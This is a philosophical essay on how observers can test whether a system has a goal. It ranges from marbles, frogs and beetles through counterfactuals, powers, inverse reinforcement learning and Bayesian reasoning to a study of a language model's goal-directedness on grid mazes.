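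Feedback leaves more outward traces, because the signals often pass through the surroundings. A dung beetle rolls its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line to avoid circling back to rivals that might steal it. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers fitted small shields to beetles' heads to block their view of the night sky. These beetles became disoriented, while others that could see the Milky Way kept to straight paths. The researchers could tell that the beetles steered by the sky without dissecting them. This would be much harder with the kidneys, where the signals travel in the blood, and an experimenter who blocks the wrong signal may wrongly conclude that there is no signal.

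So an observer can find out which end state a system reaches by watching it, but may have to look inside to decide whether that state is a goal. Anyone can see that the marble returns to the bottom of the bowl before deciding whether to call the bottom its goal. This order matters for Tugby's worry about reasoning in a circle. Looking inside can't replace watching the behaviour, however. Suppes mentions that Nagel used the knee-jerk reflex as an objection to Mayr's view that an inner programme makes a process goal-directed. The reflex follows a programme, but it isn't persistent.

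### Accepting the marble

One could also accept that the marble has a goal, but only to a very low degree. Rosenblueth and Wiener were willing to say this of a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel. Nagel feared that a concept that applied to nearly every process would be useless, but everything has a temperature, and measuring it is still useful because temperatures differ. The proposal does need a good way to rank systems by how goal-directed they are.

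Tugby suggests looking at the range of circumstances in which a system reaches its end state. The marble returns only from places inside the bowl, while a homing missile can cope with a much wider range of circumstances. This fits Nagel's fifth step, and an observer can measure the range from outside. However, the result depends on what the observer counts as part of the system. Taking the marble out of the bowl shows how little it can do if the system is the marble alone, but dismantles the system if the bowl is part of it. An engine also does badly without its governor.

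McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock rank systems in another way, as part of a general account of goal-directed behaviour. In *An externalist teleology* (2021), they argue that a larger structure, which they call a *field*, surrounds a thing and guides it towards its goal. A torpedo moves within the sound spreading out from a ship, a bacterium within a chemical gradient, and a sea turtle within the Earth's magnetic field. The sound lets the torpedo get back on course after a current drags it aside, which is persistence, and start from any point the sound reaches, which is plasticity. The torpedo's machinery is necessary, but it doesn't contain the information about where the ship is.

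*Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) uses watches to illustrate the difference. An old mechanical watch that runs slow stays slow until somebody resets it, but a modern watch that receives signals from a phone corrects itself wherever its owner goes.

On this account the marble is goal-directed because gravity guides it. McShea and Babcock hold that a system is more goal-directed the more nested levels and parallel systems it has. They rank the marble low because it has no relevant structure of its own inside the field. A bacterium has a little, since signals within it direct its smaller parts. A beetle has many nested levels of structure, and several such systems work side by side in it for steering, finding food, growth and repair.

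A common objection is that this makes fields too easy to find. For Babcock and McShea, the wall of a balloon is a field for the gas inside it, and the sloping bank of a lake is a field that directs rain into the water. They reply that the term "field" is no more permissive than "mechanism", and that they are describing a regularity among goal-directed things, not giving necessary and sufficient conditions. That is a reasonable aim, but it means finding a field around something isn't enough to show that it has a goal.

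A more serious problem with their ranking is that an outside tester cannot see levels of internal structure in a system's behaviour. A marble sinking through syrup in a bowl gets closer to the bottom with every move, so Lee and McShea's formula would give it a persistence of 1, compared with about 0.04 for their bacteria. Ranking by internal structure puts the marble below the bacteria, as expected, but requires looking inside them. Either ranking may be useful, but they measure different things.

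### Going round an obstacle

Blocking the way produces a clearer difference in behaviour. In *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, James (1918) contrasts iron filings, which stay pressed against a card, with Romeo, who finds a way past a wall. He also compares air bubbles with a frog. Bubbles released at the bottom of a pail of water rise to the surface. If an upturned jar full of water is in the way, they lodge under its closed end and stay there, although a short way down and round the rim would free them. A frog under the jar also swims up at first, because it needs air, but when it meets the glass it explores, goes back down and escapes under the rim. James concludes that with the filings "the path is fixed", while with Romeo the end is fixed and the path can vary.

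The frog's descent suggests a goal rather than a return to equilibrium, because the frog moves away from the air in order to reach it. A marble can't do this. If it rests in a small hollow halfway down the side of a bowl, it stays there, even though a slight climb over the edge would let it roll to the bottom. A swinging pendulum does move away from its lowest point, but only because its momentum carries it past, and it does so whether or not anything is in the way.

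James thought that pursuing an end by varying means was the mark of a mind, but the experiments he describes suggest that this can occur with very little mind. The physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that frogs without their cerebral hemispheres often escaped from under the jar too. In another experiment, researchers put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, and it wiped the acid off with its right foot. When they amputated that foot, the frog often used the left one. Sometimes, though, the right stump just moved through the air, as it would if the acid triggered a fixed movement. However little mind these frogs had, their behaviour changed so as to reach the same end, which is what matters for a goal in the broader sense.

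A detour doesn't always indicate a goal. A stream flows round a boulder, and the marble may jump out of its hollow if somebody shakes the bowl. The experimenter can allow for this by putting something inert in the same situation. If bubbles in a stirred jar escape as fast as the frog does, the frog's escape isn't evidence of a goal. Failing to make a detour doesn't rule out a goal either. A homing torpedo may hit a rock on its way to the ship, and a thermostat can't go round anything. If the test required detours, most of the machines that inspired the theory would be classed with the filings as having no goal.

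Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, set stricter requirements that an observer can at least partly check. The system has to start an action in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances or switch to another strategy, and then end the action appropriately, by registering success, persisting or giving up in a coherent way. The frog sets off when it needs air, changes direction at the glass and stops searching at the surface, whereas the marble moves when somebody lets go of it and stops when it runs out of energy.

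A bacterium following a chemical gradient is an intermediate case between the marble and the frog. It constantly strays off course and recovers, but the direction of each new run is random. To test how it responds to an obstacle, an experimenter would need a barrier that stops bacteria but lets the chemical through, such as a very fine mesh. If the barrier were a solid wall, the chemical would spread around its edges, and a bacterium could get past merely by following the gradient. James's card is like the mesh, because it stops the filings but not the magnet's pull.

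At a flat piece of mesh, random tumbling should eventually carry the bacterium sideways past the edge, though doubling the width of the mesh would make this take roughly four times as long. If the experimenter bent the mesh into a cup with its mouth facing down the gradient, like the jar over the frog, the bacterium would have to swim a long way against its usual bias and would seldom get out.

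## What if the goal is never reached, or several goals fit?

If James's frog had never found the rim of the jar, it would have drowned, but it would still have been trying to reach the air. Philosophers use the term *goal failure* for goal-directed behaviour that doesn't reach its goal. A homing missile may chase a decoy flare and miss the aeroplane. Okasha mentions a salmon that swims back towards the stream where it hatched, although the stream has dried up. Sometimes the goal has never existed. For centuries alchemists looked for the philosopher's stone, a substance they thought would turn cheap metals into gold.

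Such cases are awkward for theories that base goals on behaviour, because they mostly describe success. Plasticity requires different routes to a goal, but no route leads to the philosopher's stone. A stone that doesn't exist also can't send the signals that Rosenblueth and colleagues thought purposeful behaviour needs. According to Tugby, Taylor raised the problem of missing goals in his 1950 rejoinder, and the philosophers Israel Scheffler and Lowell Nissen later developed it. Nissen complained that the theories were about trial and success and left no room for failure.

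If the test no longer requires the system to ever succeed, the observer has to say which goal it failed to reach. Tugby imagines that his baby son sometimes cried at night while both parents were asleep. The boy may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, and nothing happened on those nights to show which. Scheffler's example is a cat crouching in front of a mousehole when no mouse comes out. The cat is probably waiting for a mouse, but the crouching alone would also fit a cat that was after a bird.

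An observer may not know the goal in these cases. Anyone who thinks that having a goal is just behaving in a certain way has a further problem. If the baby's crying fits milk and a cuddle equally well, this view implies that there is no fact about which one the baby wanted, which is hard to believe. The theory can't appeal to the baby's intention to settle the matter, because it is supposed to cover thermostats, which intend nothing, and to explain purposes without assuming other purposes.

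### The dog at the cave door

Scheffler also imagined a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at a door that never opens. One explanation of why leaving is still the dog's goal is that it would have gone out if the door had opened. This is a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise. Nagel sometimes used counterfactuals to write about the water in human blood. He said that if there had been more or less water, the kidneys, muscles and skin would have adjusted their activity.

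This reply fits the practice of testing, since an experimenter would write down "If I open the door, the dog will leave" before opening the door. It is still unclear whether the counterfactual means the same thing as the claim about the goal.

Nissen argued that a system can have a goal even when the counterfactual about its behavior is false. In Tugby's version of the objection, it is freezing outside the cave, and if the door opened, the dog would feel the cold and decide to stay. It is then false that the dog would leave if the door opened, so the theory implies that the dog was not trying to leave, although it was. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reports two more of Nissen's examples, in which people have a goal but would not persist. One person wants to unlock a door but would give up on seeing how intimidating the lock looked. Another sets out to lift a heavy weight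 but would pull a muscle straight away.

A defender could add the condition that the dog would leave if the door opened and its goal stayed the same. That gives the right answer, but it uses the word "goal" to explain what a goal is. The defender could avoid the word by saying that the dog would leave if the door opened in ideal conditions, but this condition still depends on the goal. Nobody could list all the ideal conditions, and Tugby argues that nobody could even recognise them without some idea of what the dog was after. Bitter cold is far from ideal for a dog that wants a stroll, but it might be perfect for a husky that wants to run in the snow.

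Tugby compares these repairs with a debate about *dispositions*, properties such as being fragile or soluble. The philosopher C. B. Martin described a live wire attached to a machine that cuts the power the instant anything touches the wire. The wire is live, yet no current would flow if somebody touched it. David Lewis answered that the counterfactual should hold fixed whatever internal property makes the wire live, for as long as the current would need to start. The same answer would work for the dog. The theorist can suppose, without mentioning goals, that whatever brain state drives the pawing lasts a few seconds after the door opens, so the cold has no time to change it.

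Lewis's condition doesn't help when the interference comes from outside the system. The philosopher Douglas Ehring described a bird of prey that regularly misses its kill and only wounds its victim. Tugby suggests that the prey might cast unusual shadows that disorientate the bird. Nothing inside the bird changes when it attacks, so even with Lewis's condition, the counterfactual is that the bird would wound its prey, although its goal is to kill. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield considered adding the condition that no obstacle is present. But if an obstacle is anything that would stop the bird from killing, the theory amounts to the claim that the bird would kill unless something stopped it. That is trivially true, in the same way that a cat would play the piano unless something stopped it.

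Counterfactuals can also suggest too many goals. Scheffler pointed out that his cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared within range. The counterfactual about getting the cream is therefore as true as the one about catching the mouse, but the cat wasn't crouching at the hole to get cream.

These objections are convincing against anyone who wants to define a goal by what a system would do in one imagined situation. They matter less to an experimenter, who can test several situations. The experimenter can open the cave door on a mild day as well as a freezing one. If the dog leaves only on the mild day, the cold probably changed its mind. To check, the experimenter can let cold air in under the closed door. If the dog stops pawing when it feels the cold, its earlier pawing is still good evidence that it wanted to leave.

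The cream also matters less once the experimenter asks what the crouching depends on. Many things would distract a cat from a mousehole, and most have nothing to do with why it is there. The experimenter could block the hole, or replace the skirting board with one that has a hole but no smell of mice. If the cat then loses interest in the hole, but a bowl of cream in the kitchen doesn't change how often it crouches there, the crouching has to do with mice.

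### Is there something inside that fixes the goal?

In 1979, the philosopher Fred Adams gave a different answer to the problem of goal failure. He held that a feedback system works with an internal representation of its target, not with signals from the target itself. In a thermostat, the position of the dial represents the target temperature. If the boiler breaks down and the room stays at 12 °C, the dial still points to 20 °C, so 20 °C is still the goal. The same answer works for goals that don't exist, such as the philosopher's stone. The alchemists could seek it because they had an idea of it.

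Tugby doubts that a thermostat literally represents anything. People can read a temperature from the dial, but the goal is supposed to belong to the thermostat whether or not anybody reads the dial. It seems the thermostat would have to represent 20 °C to itself, and it has nothing like a mind. Representing things that don't exist also looks like a mental ability, and it may already involve purposes. If so, Adams has explained goals using something that depends on goals.

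Okasha is more hopeful. He points out that cognitive scientists already describe many states of animals, and of systems within animals, as representations, without meaning that those states are conscious. Some animals pursue goals by comparing an internal representation of the goal with their present state and acting to change that state. He is less sure that this covers every case. For example, it is controversial whether anything in a tadpole's genes represents the adult frog it grows into.

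Even where representations exist, behaviour is uncertain evidence of them. *Portia* spiders hunt by taking long detours around obstacles, often losing sight of their prey on the way. Okasha describes experiments showing that the spider uses a simple rule to choose its direction from moment to moment, based on whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view. It ends up on the most direct route without planning one, although it seems to survey the ground first and plan.

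In practice, people recognise which internal part of a system represents its goal partly through the system's successes, even if that part also explains what the system is trying to do when it fails. A thermostat has a dial, a strip and a few screws. An engineer who had never seen one would identify the dial as the part that represents the goal by adjusting the parts and watching the room. When the dial is turned to 16 °C, the room settles at 16 °C.

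Tugby prefers to say that having a goal is having a certain kind of *power*. A lump of salt has the power to dissolve, and this power is for dissolving even if the salt stays dry forever. Tugby thinks a goal-directed system has more complicated powers, which can bring about an outcome from different starting points and despite disturbances. The goal is the outcome that these powers are for. The dog would go through the door in suitable circumstances because it has such a power, not the other way round. On this view failure isn't surprising, because an active power starts a process that leads to the outcome only if nothing interrupts it, and interruptions are common.

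Some critics find this no clearer than the problem it is meant to solve, because it doesn't explain to them how a power in the salt can point to an event that never happens. Tugby answers that it points to a type of event, dissolving, and that types exist even if no example of them occurs. This is a form of Platonism, which many philosophers who believe in powers don't accept. Impossible goals are harder to explain. In Ehring's example, a man named Smith tries to accelerate a spaceship past the speed of light, and it would be strange to say that he has the power to do so. Tugby thinks his Platonism may cover physically impossible goals, but he doubts that it covers logically impossible ones, such as proving a false mathematical statement. He leaves open whether such cases need a separate account based on intentions.

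The appeal to powers also does little to solve the problem of Scheffler's cat. The cat has the power to catch mice and the power to reach cream, and both satisfy Tugby's conditions. Tugby discusses a doctor who can murder people as well as heal them, and says that a kind doctor would have to change a great deal before the power to murder was available. The cat needs no such change before it can go for the cream, so this distinction doesn't settle which power it is using while it crouches.

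### What a goal is and how to recognise one

None of these accounts has won general agreement, but an experimenter can test for goals without knowing which is right. Okasha pointed out against Nagel that what makes something a goal is a separate question from how anyone can tell. Tugby also says that patterns of behaviour and counterfactual truths can be evidence of a goal without being what a goal consists in. Similarly, doctors recognised measles by its rash long before anyone knew about the virus, though the rash is only good evidence of the disease and not the disease itself.

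The baby's parents can therefore learn something about the night they slept through. On other nights they can offer milk, a toy or a cuddle in varying order and see which one stops the crying. If it is nearly always milk, milk is the best guess for that night too, especially if the boy had last been fed several hours earlier. The guess could be wrong, because that night may have been different. But what the baby wanted that night was an ordinary fact about him, and the parents have evidence about it.

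Testing is harder when the goal is missing. Nobody can give an alchemist the philosopher's stone, but somebody could give him a fake. If he tried it on a piece of lead, saw no change, threw it away and went back to work, he was probably looking for something that makes gold, not just an interesting red powder. To test the missile that was decoyed by flares, somebody could fire others of the same make at an aeroplane that releases none. If they hit it, the decoyed missile was very likely trying to hit an aeroplane too.

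In each of these examples, the observer learns about a failure from related cases, usually successes. The observer needs some reason to think that the system had the same goal in those cases as in the failure. This method doesn't help when a system fails in every situation and no related system succeeds.

### When the system succeeds

Seeing a system succeed rules out some possible goals but still leaves more than one. Suppose a machine saws three rods to the same length and joins them into a triangle. Its goal may be equal sides or equal angles. A flat triangle with equal sides always has equal angles, and vice versa, so no experiment could produce one without the other. It may be better to call these one goal with two descriptions. An experimenter could still find out whether the machine measures lengths or angles by giving it a faulty ruler.

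Other goals coincide only because of how the world happens to be. A swallow that flies south for the winter reaches warmer weather, longer days and more insects. An experimenter with a large enough aviary could provide warmth without long days, but there is no practical way to separate these conditions outdoors.

An end and a means to it often coincide as well. Every morning a woman walks to the station, catches a train and arrives at work. An observer who watches only her walk might say that her goal is to reach the station. Okasha thinks that when one effect of a behaviour leads to another, convention partly determines which one people call its function, and probably also which one they call its goal. But an experiment can often give a better answer than convention by breaking the link between the two effects. If there is a train strike and the woman takes the bus to work, the station was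 a means. If she walks to the station anyway and sits happily on the platform, being there may itself be her goal. The test works only if she knows about the strike, just as the rats in the sugar experiments had to find out that they no longer liked the sugar.

A cue can look like a goal too, as the lamp over the charging plate did. Salmon find their home stream largely by smell. If researchers gave a different stream the same smell, the fish might well swim up that one, but this would not show that they wanted the smell for its own sake. The researchers would have to see what the fish did next, such as whether they spawned there or turned back.

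### Inferring rewards from choices

Computer scientists have studied a precise version of this problem, in which they can prove how much an observer can learn from behaviour. An *agent* moves among a fixed number of *states* by choosing *actions*. The environment determines where each action leads, or how likely it is to lead to each state. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in every state. A *reward function*, R, gives each state a number for how much arriving there is worth to the agent. The rewards describe what the agent pursues and how strongly, whether or not anyone hands them out, so they contain more detail than the statement of a single goal.

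A *discount factor*, γ, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% as much, and a reward two steps later counts for 81% as much. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of inferring the rewards from the policy.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the basic theorem in 2000, and Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

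(Pπ − Pₐ)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Pπ is a table of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy. Pₐ is the same table for an agent that always takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γPπ)⁻¹R lists the value of arriving in each state and following the policy from then on. The formula means that the agent could never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy. The theorem assumes that the agent's policy is optimal and that the observer knows the environment, the discount factor γ and what the agent does in every state.

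Suppose every state has the same reward, c. Arriving in any state is then worth c/(1 − γ), so no action is better than any other and the formula reduces to 0 ≥ 0. A constant reward therefore fits every policy. However purposeful an agent looks, it may be indifferent to where it ends up and just happen to behave this way. Further experiments can't rule this out, because an indifferent agent could happen to do anything in them too.

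An example with two states shows what is left. An agent can be in room A or room B, and at each step it can stay or switch. The experimenter sees that it leaves A for B and then stays in B. With γ at 0.9, arriving in B is worth

R(B) × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10R(B)

If the agent arrived in A, it would get R(A) and then go to B, which is worth

R(A) + 0.9 × 10R(B) = R(A) + 9R(B)

Its policy is optimal if 10R(B) is at least R(A) + 9R(B), which simplifies to R(B) ≥ R(A). Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B fit the behaviour, but so do 3 and 7, −5 and −4, or 2 and 2.

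Most of this variety is harmless. Amin and Singh prove that adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes which policies are optimal. They compare this to counting money in cents instead of dollars. If the experimenter rescales the rewards so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, the first three pairs all become 0 and 1. Only the last pair is different, because it describes an agent that is indifferent between the two states. So with two states and an optimal agent, one test reveals everything about the rewards that behaviour can reveal.

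### Choosing better environments

With more states, behavior in a single environment usually fits several goals that really differ. Amin and Singh describe a maze in which the agent always takes a shortest path to a square x and stays there. When one of the shortest paths passes through another square, y, the agent takes that path. It may value y as well as x, or y may just be a place on the way, which is the problem of ends and means again.

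The experimenter can separate the two by moving the walls. Amin and Singh imagine an agent that goes to y instead of x when x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four. So y is more than a place on the way. The choice also gives some idea of how much y is worth. Suppose that γ is 0.8, that the other squares are worth nothing and that the agent stays wherever it goes. Preferring y at four steps to x at eleven means that

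0.8⁴ × R(y) ≥ 0.8¹¹ × R(x)

so y is worth at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, as much as x.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere can find every reward as precisely as desired, apart from the choice of units. The experimenter first looks for the agent's favourite state. With eight states, one experiment can compare four pairs, with the states in each pair serving as room A and room B. The four preferred states then go into a second experiment, and the remaining two into a third. Three similar experiments find the least favourite state.

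The experimenter then offers the agent gambles. Suppose the best state is worth 1, the worst 0, and a third state, C, is worth 0.3, though the experimenter doesn't know this yet. The agent can either stay in C or take an even chance of ending up forever in the best state or the worst. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent takes it, which shows that C is worth no more than 0.5. If the chance of the best state is only 25%, the agent stays in C, so C must be worth at least 0.25. At 37.5% it gambles again. Each choice halves the range of possible values for C, and the experimenter can test all the states at once. Ten rounds determine each state's reward to within a thousandth, bringing the total to about sixteen experiments for eight states.

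The proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent chooses perfectly in every environment and wants the same things in all of them, and that the experimenter can see its whole policy. The result also doesn't apply to an agent that is indifferent to everything. An animal that learns, tires or gets hungry between trials breaks the assumptions, as does a dog that changes its mind about going out. Amin and Singh say it is unrealistic to suppose that an experimenter could control an environment as completely as the proof requires.

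They therefore also ran simulations in which the experimenter could only build walls. An agent moved about a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. A program tried to work out these values from the agent's policies. With a single maze, even the best version of a standard method misjudged at least one square by more than 5. Another program chose its mazes one after another, each time looking for the maze that would rule out the most reward functions. After 25 mazes, its largest error averaged 0.27. The best of the programs that picked mazes at random had a largest error of 0.97.

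That difference matters because an error of 0.97 is big enough to hide one of the lesser goals completely. A program with an error of 0.27 could distinguish a square worth 1 from one worth 0. The simulations therefore support choosing perturbations that separate the remaining explanations. They provide little evidence about real animals, since the simulated agent never made a mistake.

### When the system may be making mistakes

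Real systems make mistakes, and some make the same ones every time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without assuming that the agent chooses well. They describe an agent by its reward function and its *planner*, the procedure that turns rewards into a policy. The observer sees only the policy. A perfect planner always finds an optimal policy, while a poor one may be forgetful, short-sighted or biased.

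Their first theorem says that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from those rewards. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the rewards and always produces the observed policy, which is allowed because the theorem puts no limits on what a planner can be. The theorem also assumes that the observer already knows exactly what the agent would do in every possible state, so more experiments would add nothing.

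The agent with two rooms shows how this works. All three of these descriptions predict that it leaves A for B and stays there.

| Value of A | Value of B | How the agent plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | It chooses the option worth most to it |
| 1 | 0 | It chooses the option worth least to it |
| Any number | Any number | It follows a fixed rule that leads to B, whatever the rooms are worth |

In the second row, the agent prefers A but always chooses wrongly. Gambles don't distinguish it from the first agent either. If the first agent values C at 0.3, the reversed agent values it at 0.7 and picks whichever option has the lower average value. An even chance of A or B is worth 0.5 to each agent, and both take it. When the chance of B falls to 25%, the gamble is worth 0.75 to the reversed agent, so it stays in C, as the first agent does. Amin and Singh's method would produce the same rewards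 for both agents and would be completely wrong about one of them.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the reversed agent, even if it seems far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Reversing both the rewards and the planner takes little more than two minus signs, so the reversed explanation is almost exactly as simple as the original. An explanation with a fixed rule is about as simple as any explanation can be, because every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and this one contains hardly anything else. The same is true of an explanation in which the agent's only desire is to do whatever it does at each moment. These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design one that makes the sensible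 explanation very short, but they hold for any language that can express such basic operations briefly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic explanation of a person would be longer than these trivial ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic explanation would have to include the size of every such bias. This part of their argument is a conjecture about human beings. A torpedo's rewards and planning might be quite simple to describe, but simplicity would still not distinguish the true description from the reversed one.

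Someone who wants to help the agent can do harm by choosing the wrong explanation. Suppose a helper has to decide where the agent should live. Choosing B is best if the first row is right and worst if the second is. Moving the agent back and forth between the rooms leads to about half of the worst possible loss in either case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem: if any reward function is possible, then for every policy there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the greatest possible loss.

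How far this undermines tests for goals depends on what a goal is. In the broad sense of "goal", which doesn't require a mind, the agent's goal is B in both of the first two rows. The reversed agent "wants" A only in a sense that makes no difference to where it goes. For a torpedo, the difference may be only a choice of words, since engineers can describe the same controller as minimising its error or maximising its accuracy. A person's goal, though, can differ from what their behaviour suggests. Someone who has tried to give up smoking nine times and is smoking now may well want to stop, and an observer who inferred the goal from the behaviour alone would get it wrong.

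Ehring's bird of prey falls between the torpedo and the smoker. It may be trying to kill and failing, or trying to wound and succeeding. An experimenter could let it hunt in light that casts no shadows. If it then killed its prey cleanly, most people would conclude that it had been trying to kill all along, which assumes that the light affected its aim and not its goal. Behaviour alone can't rule out that the bird wants to wound in one light and kill in the other, and is good at both. Everitt and colleagues had to make a similar assumption about how hard language models try on short tasks.

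Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about which aims and mistakes are likely, and that these assumptions can't have come from watching behaviour alone. They hope that a small set of such assumptions will let an observer work out the rest from the data.

For animals and machines, some of the assumptions can come from studying their internal parts. If a physiologist examined the inside of the bird's eyes and found that hard shadows make it misjudge distance, we would have a reason to blame its aim without first deciding what the bird wants.

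## How strong is the evidence?

Passing a test gives what Tugby calls prima facie evidence of a goal, and that evidence can be weak or strong. The wheeled machine reached the plate from new starting places but then followed the lamp. The experimenter can use probabilities to work out how much each result should change their mind.

### What further tests add

Suppose the experimenter assigns a probability of one third to each of three explanations: the machine seeks the plate, it seeks the brightest place, or it repeats fixed movements. The experimenter then estimates how likely the machine would be to reach the plate from a new start under each explanation. A machine seeking the plate or the brightest place would probably reach the plate, though a wheel might slip, so the estimate is 0.9 for both explanations. A machine repeating fixed movements would reach it only by chance, so the estimate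 for that explanation is 0.1.

Bayes' rule updates the probability of each explanation by multiplying its old probability by the chance of the result if that explanation were true, then dividing by the sum of these products for all the explanations. Since the three explanations began equally probable, the probability that the machine seeks the plate is now 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1), or 0.474. The experimenter then moves the lamp and applies the rule again. The chance that a plate-seeking machine goes to the lamp is set at 0.2, because it may be using the light to find the plate.

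| | Seeks the plate | Seeks the brightest place | Repeats fixed movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Chance of reaching the plate from a new start | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability after it does | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.053 |
| Chance of going to the moved lamp | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Probability after it does | 0.181 | 0.814 | 0.005 |

Repeating the first test can never show whether the machine is seeking the plate or the light. Each arrival multiplies both probabilities by 0.9, so they stay equal however often the machine arrives. After ten arrivals, each would be almost exactly a half. Moving the lamp once, however, makes light-seeking 4.5 times as probable as plate-seeking.

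The result also depends on the experimenter's starting probabilities. Someone who had read "self-charging" on the machine's case might start with 0.9 for the plate and 0.05 for each of the others. The same two results would then leave the plate at 0.80 and the light at 0.20. Both experimenters would agree that moving the lamp had multiplied the odds of the light over the plate by 4.5, even though they disagreed about what the machine is probably seeking.

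The evidence is only prima facie because a later result can overturn an earlier one. Suppose the machine leaves the lamp, circles outwards and stops on the plate. If a misled plate-seeker would do this 70% of the time and the other two kinds of machine only 5% of the time, the first experimenter's probability that the machine seeks the plate rises from 0.181 to 0.76. These figures leave out any explanation that nobody has listed. For example, an operator steering the machine towards lamps by radio would fit the first two results as well as light-seeking does.

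### Why varied tests count for more

On these figures, ten arrivals from new starts would make fixed movements about 3.5 billion times less probable than plate-seeking. This greatly overstates the evidence, because it assumes that a machine with fixed movements would have to get lucky separately each time. Perhaps the 0.1 stands for a one-in-ten chance that the floor slopes down to the plate. If so, the machine will roll there from every starting place, and the tenth arrival adds almost no evidence beyond the first. A board across the route, or a level floor in another room, would be a better tenth test, because the slope would not explain success in either case.

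In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett turns this preference for variety into a condition on explaining behaviour by thoughts and wants, which he calls the unity condition. A goal must unite a class of behaviour that no single mechanistic generalisation covers. A thermostat fails this condition because one such generalisation covers everything that the goal of keeping the room near 68 °F would explain: the thermostat's switch closes whenever its temperature falls to 66 °F and opens whenever it rises to 70 °F.

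Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) gives a similar example of an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water, so a single trigger explains all its feeding. By contrast, a hunting animal might run, dig, climb or keep still in response to various sights, smells and sounds. The only thing these occasions have in common is that the animal had evidence that some action would bring it food, and took that action. Someone who knows this can predict that the animal will go after a rabbit somehow, even in a situation it has never met before.

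What counts as one trigger depends on the animal's senses. A predator may seem to a human observer to be responding to many different signs that its prey is frightened, when it is detecting the same smell each time. To show that an animal isn't really trying to escape from leopards, a skeptic has to find a simpler rule of this kind that covers the same escapes. Bennett, in *Cognitive ethology*, calls such an explanation a "killjoy" rival.

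Christopher Peacocke objected that an animal with only one way of catching flies would then have no goal. Bennett accepted this if one kind of stimulus triggers one kind of movement, but not if many different clues can trigger it. Donald Davidson took Bennett to mean that an animal could lose its goal when somebody discovered a single mechanism. Bennett replied that the answer depends on whether such a mechanism exists, not on whether anyone knows about it, so the discovery would show that the earlier explanation had always been wrong.

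The condition is too strict for goals in the broad sense, which a thermostat can have. It also leaves some doubt about what counts as a single generalisation, and Bennett admits that it is a matter of degree. But the condition is a good guide to choosing tests. The rule "turn towards the side that gets more light" would explain the wheeled machine's arrivals from twenty starting places and its trip to the moved lamp. That rule would no longer be enough if the machine could also find the plate in the dark by warmth, and by following the wall when somebody covered its heat sensor.

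Bennett thinks it makes no difference in principle whether these varied cases come from experiments or from patient watching. That seems right, but in the closed room nobody would have seen the lamp away from the plate unless they moved it.

### Why a failed test is ambiguous

A machine that gets stuck behind the board may lack the goal, or it may be unable to steer around obstacles or detect the plate from there. Its goal may also have changed, perhaps because the battery is now full.

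A failure is usually weaker evidence than a success. Suppose a plate-seeker would get round the board half the time, and a machine that wasn't seeking the plate would do so 5% of the time. Starting from even odds, a success raises the probability of plate-seeking to 0.91, but a failure lowers it only to 0.34, because a plate-seeker also fails half the time. The experimenter can make failure more informative by first checking that the machine can get round boards, as Everitt and colleagues did when they measured language models' abilities separately.

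Without some limit, someone defending the claim that a system has a goal could explain away any failure to pursue it by attributing an odd belief to the system. A dog that walks past a full bowl might want food and think the bowl is empty. In *Reading minds in behaviour*, Bennett looks for a principled limit on adjusting the attributed beliefs and desires to fit the behaviour. Beliefs have to fit the animal's surroundings and what its senses can detect, which an experimenter can check. Desires should stay fairly constant unless something known about the animal has changed, such as when it has just gorged itself. If the dog can see and smell the bowl and hasn't eaten since yesterday, it becomes hard to believe that it wants food but thinks the bowl is empty.

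Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate these possibilities in tests of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model had to move one square at a time to a goal on a map with walls. The researchers had found that even leading models did badly when shown only part of a map, so they showed the whole map to remove one source of missing information. The model chose the best move less often on larger maps and on maps with more walls, as one would expect if ability was the limit. Rotating or reflecting a map, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference.

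They also trained small programs to reconstruct, from the network's internal activity, the model's map of its own location and the goal's. The reconstructed maps were coarse but roughly right, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with them. A wrong move can therefore be a sensible move based on a mistaken map, and an observer who saw only the moves would find it hard to tell this apart from the model not having the goal.

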